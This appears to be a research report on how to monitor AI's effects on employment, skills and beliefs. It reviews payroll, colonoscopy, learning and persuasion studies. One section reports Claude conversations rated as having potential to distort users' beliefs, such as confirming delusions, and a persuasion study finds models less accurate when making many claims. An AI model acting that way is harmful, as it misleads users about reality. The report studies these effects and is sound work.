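A survey can miss a harm if the people harmed stop answering. Suppose 10% of teenagers are depressed, and at first they are as likely to respond as anyone else. Later, only 30% of depressed teenagers respond, compared with 50% of the others. Of every 1,000 teenagers, 30 who are depressed and 450 who aren't will answer, so the survey will show a rate of 6.3%. Even if the true rate had risen to 12%, the survey would show a fall from 10% to 7.6%. Researchers can check for this by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't respond, or by comparing the survey with records that don't depend on who answers, such as prescriptions.

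Targets can distort an indicator as well. The EPA's early limits applied to the average lead content of a refiner's leaded and unleaded gasoline combined. As drivers switched to unleaded, a refiner could put more lead in each leaded gallon and still meet the limit. According to the D.C. Circuit, the EPA estimated that counting only leaded gallons would reduce lead use in 1990 from 38.8 billion grams to 16.2 billion. A limit on the share of chatbot users in distress would have the same weakness, because a company could meet it by attracting millions of casual users. It could also adjust its classifier to flag fewer people. Publishing the number of users in distress as well as the share would expose the first tactic, and outside auditors with a fixed classifier could catch the second.

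An alarm can miss a slow change if its baseline moves too. Suppose essay scores fall by half a point a year, and an alarm sounds when a score is at least 2 points below the average of the previous three years. That average is always 1 point above the current score, so the alarm never sounds, although scores fall 5 points in a decade. The alarm would sound in the fourth year if the baseline were fixed. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to interpret as other things change, so an agency should keep both, using the moving one to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to detect drift.

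### Indicator programs in 2026

Most AI indicators running in 2026 measure exposure or count incidents, except in employment, where a Stanford dashboard tracks jobs. The Pew surveys, Anthropic's usage data and the estimates of AI-assisted writing in biomedical papers measure exposure, while the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database count incidents.

Data on early effects come mainly from companies, and Gomez and colleagues describe these disclosures as research snapshots rather than continuous feeds. Anthropic's disclosure comes closest to a time series. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations and found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in 1,000. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

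The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models include duties to collect and analyze data after a product's release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how to analyze the data. Researchers can calculate a rate from California's records for self-driving cars, but only for collisions, which are discrete incidents.

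## Detecting labor displacement

Employment is easier to study than most outcomes that AI might affect, because payroll and tax records go back well before ChatGPT. But displacement covers four outcomes that researchers have to measure separately: layoffs, hires that employers never make, lower pay, and worse jobs.

Layoffs leave a record, although employers seldom give AI as the reason (none ticked New York's checkbox for it). Lower pay appears in payrolls, but averages can mislead. If a team has eight senior staff on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, average pay is $90,000. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $100,000 although nobody got a raise. Researchers therefore have to follow the same people over time or compare the starting pay of new hires. Moves into worse jobs are easy to miss because a trained accountant working in a bar still counts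 as employed.

A missing hire, like the six at the firm that takes on four beginners instead of ten, has no identifiable victim who could report it. The loss appears only in totals:

change in employment = hires − departures

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 young people, and each year 300 leave and 300 join. If hires fall to 250, employment falls by 5% in a year without any layoffs.

### US payrolls

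The most detailed evidence of such a fall comes from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure ratings, divided them into five groups from least to most exposed, and split the workers into six age groups. These are the changes in employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026:

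| Workers | Change |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed groups | +10% |

There is no sign of widespread job loss across the economy. But for every 100 young workers in occupations exposed to AI in 2022, there were only 89 in 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as those of young workers in less exposed occupations, there would have been 110, which is a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

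The 19% measures the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations relative to their employment in other occupations, not the share of young people who lost work to AI. For every 1,000 young workers in 2022, 570 were in exposed occupations and 430 were in others. Those numbers changed to 507 and 473, so total employment fell by only 20. Some of the 43 extra workers in other occupations may be people who would otherwise have become programmers. They widen the gap twice, by lowering the first number and raising the second. If both groups would have shrunk by 2% without AI, exposed occupations would have had 559 young workers, and the shortfall would be 9%.

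The gap came from hiring. Young workers' departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees. Base pay changed little with exposure for workers overall, for those who stayed with one firm and for new hires. However, the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

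Employment growth also varied with the kind of AI use. Using Anthropic's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude (automating use) from those in which they mostly work with it (collaborative use). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point from age 41. Collaborative use was not associated with a decline at any age. This is their best evidence that AI is involved, since few other explanations would predict that pattern.

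### Three cautions about the 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as descriptive rather than causal, and they discuss three weaknesses.

Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work survived the pandemic better. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pandemic gain had disappeared by November 2022, so the last 17 points can't be a return to normal. This is a good answer to the claim that employers were only correcting a hiring boom, but it doesn't rule out a lasting change that began during the pandemic, such as remote work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results monthly on its Canaries dashboard, also notes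 that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls. It says earlier declines probably had other causes, so part of the 19% is probably unrelated to AI.

The results also weaken after adjustment for education. Without controls, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this to 9.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 1. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the estimate drops to 5.9 points and could easily be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects employment, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes some of the effect they want to measure.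 The data are not enough to settle this, partly because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few close comparisons. But even among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones lost young workers relative to the others, which a problem specific to graduates would not explain.

The third weakness is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people in the most exposed group fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey (interval −5.5 to +1.1). The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, but without weights the gap is still only 4.7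 points. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the sample includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, so some of the missing hires may have gone to firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change is consistent across sources but its size may be specific to their sample.

A summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after improvements to the data. The 19% is good evidence of a change among ADP's clients, but a poor estimate of AI's effect on young Americans as a whole.

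### Danish workers who use chatbots

Occupational ratings don't record who uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in Denmark in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. Their late 2024 round reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, and Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences to compare people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not.

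Two years after ChatGPT's launch, adopters' earnings and hours had changed no differently from non-adopters'. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and in each of the 11 occupations. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did tended to move into better-paid work.

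A survey of employed people misses anyone who was never hired, but Humlum and Vestergaard also compared hiring across workplaces. They found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, yet the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is strong evidence against the simplest account of displacement, in which a firm adopts a chatbot and then stops hiring beginners.

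However, many workers used chatbots even where employers did not encourage it. Where employers encouraged chatbots and supplied tools and training, 93% of workers had used one at work, compared with about 40% where employers did none of this. If hiring fell in proportion to the share of staff who had used chatbots, comparing these two kinds of workplace would capture only about 57% of the fall in the workplaces that encouraged them (the 53-point gap ÷ 93).

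### American graduates in summer 2026

If AI had closed off entry-level jobs, unemployment among new graduates might have risen. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this with the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly employment survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's as their highest degree. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

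Unemployment among young graduates did not jump, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one recently, who may well include discouraged graduates. Adding these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two points but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a real change. If a survey of 1,000 recent graduates each summer found 7% unemployed, the rate would have to move by more than two percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same survey too noisy to track young people in particular occupations. Fairlie and Wu's result makes a large jump in graduate unemployment unlikely, but it provides little information about which jobs the graduates got.

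### French hires and departures

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that French employers were hiring fewer young people on permanent contracts, especially in occupations exposed to AI. They used administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen since November 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. This gap shrinks with age, as it does in the US payroll data.

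The French figure measures hires, while the similar American figure of 19% measures the number of people employed. Departures in France also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Fewer departures mean fewer vacancies. If a firm of 100 people normally loses and replaces 20 a year, and only 15 leave, it can hire a quarter fewer people without shrinking. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

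Employees may be staying in their jobs because they fear a weak job market, so young people outside the firm can lose openings even if AI has replaced no work. Le Monde Informatique reports a loss of about 75,000 permanent hires a year in exposed occupations. If that is the whole 28.3% fall, about 20,000 of those hires would have been lost even if hiring had fallen only at the rate of the least exposed occupations. That leaves about 55,000 to explain.

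Other studies find problems for workers early in their careers. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that found young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, and attributes part of the decline to AI. *AI Slows Youth Hiring Without Increasing Overall Unemployment* (2026) reports that a March 2026 study by Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed jobs but slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25.

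### How the findings fit together

These results seem to conflict, but they answer different questions.

| Study | People | Outcome | Comparison | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employees of ADP's clients | Number employed | More and less exposed occupations | June 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 exposed occupations | Pay, hours and hiring | Adopters and non-adopters | December 2024 |
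| Fairlie and Wu | US graduates aged 22 to 25 | Unemployment | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates | August 2026 |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French employees | Permanent hires and departures | More and less exposed occupations | March 2026 |

Young people's employment can fall sharply in AI-exposed occupations while their unemployment hardly changes. In the ADP data, growth in other occupations offset most of the fall, and the age group lost only 2% of its jobs overall. A graduate who took one of those other jobs would not count as unemployed, even if the job was worse.

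The dates also matter because the Danish records stop at the end of 2024, and the American gap has widened since then. The Danish study covers chatbots, and its data end before Anthropic released Claude Code, which works more independently than they do.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect AI has on both. Suppose two rival firms each hire ten beginners a year and only one adopts AI. The adopter cuts its hiring to seven. Its rival loses customers, or expects to adopt AI soon, and also cuts to seven. The comparison shows no effect, although six jobs have disappeared. It can even get the direction wrong. If the adopter wins so much business that it hires 11 people while its rival hires six, AI appears to create five jobs when total hiring has fallen from 20 to 17. Comparing occupations avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that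 affects exposed occupations.

### Rival explanations

Several other causes could explain weak hiring of beginners, and they need not exclude one another.

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation reacts to rates left the 17.9-point gap almost unchanged, at 17.8. But the measure of that reaction comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss effects on office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

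Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the ADP result, and excluding technology firms reduces it only slightly.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming argues in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work rather than AI. OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do from home, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations exposed to AI did worse both among jobs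 that people can do remotely and among jobs they can't. Adjusting for remote work reduced their gap only to 15.2 points. Another team, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much more of the gap. The causes may also overlap, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

The job market may simply be hard for all young people. The OECD (2026) finds that conditions for new entrants worsened across its member countries before large language models became common, and that current evidence does not show that AI is responsible. Employ America, a research group, traces the decline in graduates' employment advantage back to the 2010s. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness, because unemployment rose for young people with and without degrees. This is a good argument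 against AI being the main cause of youth unemployment, but a less persuasive one against AI having any effect, since graduates who can't find professional jobs may compete with non-graduates for other work. General weakness also doesn't explain why young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI and grew in other occupations.

### A monitoring design

Separating these explanations requires more than one series. An agency could follow the following figures every month, by age and occupation:

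- hires, departures and the number employed, from payroll or tax records
- starting pay, and the pay of people who stay with the same employer
- hours, contract type and the share of graduates in jobs that don't require a degree
- AI use by occupation, industry and region, including use at firms without an AI policy

Each rival explanation then predicts a different pattern:

| Rival explanation | What to compare | Pattern that favors AI | Pattern that favors the rival |
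|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Exposed occupations that react strongly or weakly to rates | Both decline, even after rates fall | Only rate-sensitive occupations decline, and they recover when rates fall |
| Post-pandemic correction | Young people's relative employment now and in 2018–2019 | The decline continues well below the old level | The decline stops near the old level |
| Remote work | Exposed jobs done on site, such as bank tellers, and remote jobs with little exposure, such as therapists | Hiring of young tellers falls | Hiring of young therapists falls |
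| Weak demand for all beginners | Exposed jobs and jobs that AI hardly affects | Exposed jobs decline further | All decline about equally |
| Fewer people leaving | Hires and departures in the same occupation | Hires fall by more than departures | Both fall by the same number |

The ADP data already favor AI as an explanation over interest rates and a post-pandemic correction, but not decisively over remote work. Seasonal work for teenagers is a useful data series for jobs that AI hardly affects. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) reports that hiring for such work had slowed by summer 2025, which AI can't easily explain.

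A sharper test would use the dates when AI became able to do particular tasks. If AI could prepare company accounts a year before it could handle insurance claims, hiring of junior accountants should fall before hiring of junior claims handlers. Changes in interest rates or remote work would not be expected to produce that order. Researchers should publish the expected order in advance and keep the exposure ratings fixed. The evidence would count against AI as the cause if the gap stopped growing while AI use in exposed occupations kept rising, or if young people lost as many jobs where AI assists workers as where it replaces their tasks.

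The agency should compare whole industries or regions as well as firms, to capture effects on non-adopters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 19% in the US states that use Claude most, and that the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. This is only suggestive, because states differ in many other ways, but comparing states includes the firms that lost business to adopters.

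The agency should also follow people who never enter an exposed occupation. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures exposure by college major, based on the jobs that earlier graduates in each major took. A computer science graduate then counts as exposed even if no software company ever hires them, so lost hiring would show up as a change in what that year's graduates do and earn.

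Experienced workers are a useful comparison group only while AI does not affect their jobs. If AI began to replace them too, the employment gap between younger and older workers would narrow even as the total harm grew. The agency should therefore set alert thresholds for the number of people employed in each age group as well as for the gap between them.

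## Detecting damage to knowledge and reasoning

No record tracks how well people reason or how much they know in the way that payrolls track jobs. Damage to knowledge and reasoning also covers individual skill, the accuracy of beliefs, and the variety and reliability of shared sources, and these can change independently. For example, students may get worse at writing an argument while their beliefs become more accurate. Each part therefore needs its own outcome measure, baseline and study design.

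| Part | Possible outcome | Baseline from before AI | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | Score on a supervised test without AI | Test results or archived scripts from 2019 | The same test repeated every year, plus randomized trials |
| Accuracy of belief | Share of factual questions answered correctly | Questions from old surveys, with the answers brought up to date | Randomized trials for AI's effect, repeated surveys for the trend |
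| Variety and reliability of shared sources | Similarity between texts; share of claims that fact-checkers confirm; number of contributors | Archived texts and site records | Difference-in-differences between topics, languages or sites |

### Doctors who use AI on some days

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

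The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 6-percentage-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The main rival explanation is a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. A change in patients would explain both falls, but a loss of skill would explain the second only if it outweighed the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated that help, because the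 doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI.

Chance may also have contributed. The centers with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been unusually high by luck. Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

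A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The results are also compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who are used to AI may pay less attention without it, then recover after they stop using it.

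### Students who learn with AI

Randomized trials avoid the problem of changing patients, but their results depend on how students use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group of the students use AI, then tested everyone without it.

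The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), although chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.07). Students with AI also admitted more often to breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the initial gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

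Other trials found harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high school students practiced math with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Access improved practice results by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

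Study time may explain part of the difference. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and both used nearly all of it. Outside a laboratory, students can use AI to finish sooner. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online math platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must solve by manipulating an on-screen graph. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Response times on supervised placement tests showed no such change.

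Students also seem to have learned less. On the supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For students who had answered 60% correctly, that would be a fall to about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI during the test. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no explanation that leaves out AI predicts this reversal.

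That argument is weaker than it looks, because the two changes may have separate causes. Cheating would explain the rise on unsupervised tests whatever caused the fall on supervised ones. The study has millions of records of study time, but the supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers, and its interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Those answers begin in mid-2020, so the whole baseline is from the pandemic. Later students were younger when the pandemic disrupted their schooling, and that disruption may have affected word problems more. The two types of problem did not clearly diverge before ChatGPT, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. The study is good evidence that students changed how they work, but only suggestive evidence that they learned less as a result.

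Small studies of brain activity add little to this. Lower activity in someone who is writing with AI may only mean that the AI is doing some of the work. It doesn't establish that the person writes worse without AI the next day. Such studies also measure many brain regions and frequencies, so some differences will arise by chance. With 18 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.93 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than three times the effect that Contractor and Reyes found.

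### Persuasion and the accuracy of beliefs

AI can change what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

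Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and those claims were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims.

These experiments measured agreement with policies, and someone who changes their mind about a tax has not necessarily become less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI changed behavior such as signing petitions, which also does not show whether people became less accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers.

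*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by a similar amount on average when it argued against it. Belief fell by 40 points or more in 16% of participants when the AI argued against the theory, but rose by that much in only 7% when it argued in favor.

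Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested the more common case, in which people look something up with an AI that nobody has instructed to mislead them. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, reports that people who researched political topics with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. People who used a search engine improved by almost exactly the same amount. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found that ChatGPT users learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than people with no internet resources, but about as much as Google users.

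The choice of comparison therefore matters a great deal. Chatbots inform people who would otherwise have looked nothing up but may add little for those who would have searched anyway.

### Signs of distorted judgment in Claude conversations

Experiments can't reveal how often AI distorts people's judgment in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Anthropic analyzed, all from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential", which takes three forms:

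- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. A severe case is one in which Claude confirms a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

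Another copy of Claude rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential was the form most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The evidence of a rising trend comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The topics changed over that time, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed, whether users became more willing to discuss personal problems, or whether different people began to leave ratings.

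None of these figures measures harm in users' lives. A doctor's appointment also has disempowerment potential, as Sharma and colleagues point out, because the doctor shapes how patients understand their health. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a false belief, but they saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow what the user did next. They also had no comparison group to suggest what the user would have believed without Claude.

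Rating errors also matter at such low rates, because one false severe rating in every 2,000 conversations would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Asking users would not resolve this either, because they gave more thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others.

### Variety and reliability of shared sources

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. Suppose 100 people each suggest a use for an empty building and produce 40 different ideas between them. If they all consult the same chatbot, each suggestion may be better, but the group may produce only 25 different ideas. As with financial herding, the loss would not be visible in any one person's work.

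The experimental evidence is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite experiments on writing and brainstorming in which AI reduced the variety of a group's ideas, but they found no such effect on their students' essays. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between essays was 0.788 without AI and only 0.003 higher with it. But all the students answering a question had the same introductory reading, so their essays were already similar. AI access also raised the share of text a detector attributed to AI by only 22 percentage points, which would dilute any effect.

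Researchers could study variety outside the laboratory by measuring how similar archived texts of the same kind and length are to one another each year. They would have to compare texts on the same topics, because a pandemic makes medical papers more alike whether or not anyone uses AI.

Shared sources can also decline because fewer people maintain them. The fall in Wikipedia's search traffic after Google introduced AI summaries matters mainly if editors leave too, so the number of active editors would be a better indicator. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, leaves no public answer for others to read and correct. Fewer posts would do little harm if the missing questions were repeats, so researchers could count only questions that hadn't been asked before. They could also compare topics that chatbots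 handled well from the start with topics they handled badly.

Reliability has to be measured directly, and fact-checkers could do this by checking a random sample of claims from the same set of sites every year, without knowing which year each claim came from. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% would take about 8,150 claims per year, using the same formula as for the depression study.

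### Why laboratory effects don't add up

It is tempting to multiply an experimental result by the number of AI users, but at least three quantities matter:

average effect on the population = share of people exposed × initial effect × share of the effect that lasts

If 5% of adults have a political conversation with a persuasive AI that moves them by 9.4 points, and 39% of the shift remains a month later, the average opinion will have moved by about 0.2 points. If half of those conversations push the other way, individual opinions change but the average doesn't. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants, doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with AI.

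The calculation can also give too low a figure, because a one-session experiment misses the effects of the hundreds of conversations people may have and of ambient exposure, which can affect even people who have no conversations. For skills, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the largest records of AI use contain no learning outcomes, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. The ALEKS study is one of the few exceptions.

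### Too many outcomes to choose from

Researchers can measure reasoning in dozens of ways, so they have many chances to find harm or benefit by luck. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the result depended heavily on the measure. The share of patients with at least one adenoma fell clearly. The average number of adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which chance could explain (p = 0.07). The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063.

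Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers publish their main outcome, exclusions and method of analysis before they see the results. Contractor and Reyes specified their main measures of essay quality in advance, and Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three of their experiments. Researchers can still explore other outcomes, but readers know which results were predicted.

Preregistration is less convincing when the data already exist, because researchers may have seen them. It also doesn't establish that the chosen analysis was the best one. Specification-curve analysis addresses this by running every reasonable version. Suppose a study of AI and reading skill could use four outcomes, three measures of AI use, two baseline years, two sets of confounders and two rules for excluding participants. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 96 analyses. Researchers then:

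1. run all 96 and sort the estimates from lowest to highest, which gives the curve
2. mark which choices produced each estimate, to see whether the result depends on one of them
3. shuffle the records of AI use among participants at random, so that any real link disappears, and run all 96 again
4. repeat the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times, and count how often chance alone produces a median estimate as far from zero as the real one

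If only 12 shuffles in 1,000 do so, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffles are necessary because the 96 analyses use the same people, so 80 negative estimates are not 80 independent pieces of evidence.

Results that agree across the curve can still be wrong. If struggling readers use AI more and none of the 96 analyses adjusts for earlier reading skill, all 96 may suggest harm that AI did not cause. Researchers can also influence the curve by choosing which analyses count as reasonable, so they should preregister the list of analyses too.

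### The case that AI raises knowledge

Some evidence suggests that AI improves knowledge on balance. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In an experiment by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide helped voters answer in-depth questions about ballot measures and made them less overconfident. AI can also talk people out of conspiracy theories.

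This is a strong argument against assuming that AI must make people less knowledgeable, but it is weaker evidence about AI's net effect in ordinary life, because many of the pooled experiments tested specially designed tutors and the voter chatbot drew on an official guide. Students who choose their own tools and hours may let AI do the work. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9% of the AI users in their experiment as mainly using it this way, and the advantage those students had on their first essays was gone a week later.

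The average effect therefore depends on how common each kind of use is. If AI raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations among students who used it as a tutor and lowered them by 0.3 among those who let it do the work, the average gain would disappear once half the students were in the second group.

### A repeated test of unaided skill

A test should distinguish harmless reliance on a tool from a decline that leaves people unable to judge AI output. Sharma and colleagues give navigating by GPS instead of the stars as an example of harmless reliance.

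The test has to include work without AI, because people's results with AI are a poor guide to their skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped board game players while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage afterward, and the players who did best with AI tended to do worse without it.

Suppose an education ministry tests a random sample of 17-year-olds every spring on problems that require them to evaluate an argument. It assigns each student at random to one of three groups:

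- Students in the unaided group solve the problems under supervision. Half the problems come from a test used in 2019.
- Students in the checking group receive AI-written solutions, some containing mistakes that the examiners planted, and decide which to accept.
- Students in the refresher group get an hour of practice and then solve the same problems as the unaided group.

If unaided scores fall, the other two groups help to explain what the fall means:

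| Planted mistakes noticed | Scores after the refresher | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As many as before | Recover | Harmless reliance on a tool |
| As many as before | Stay low | A lasting loss that matters mainly when AI is unavailable |
| Fewer | Recover | A harmful decline that practice can reverse |
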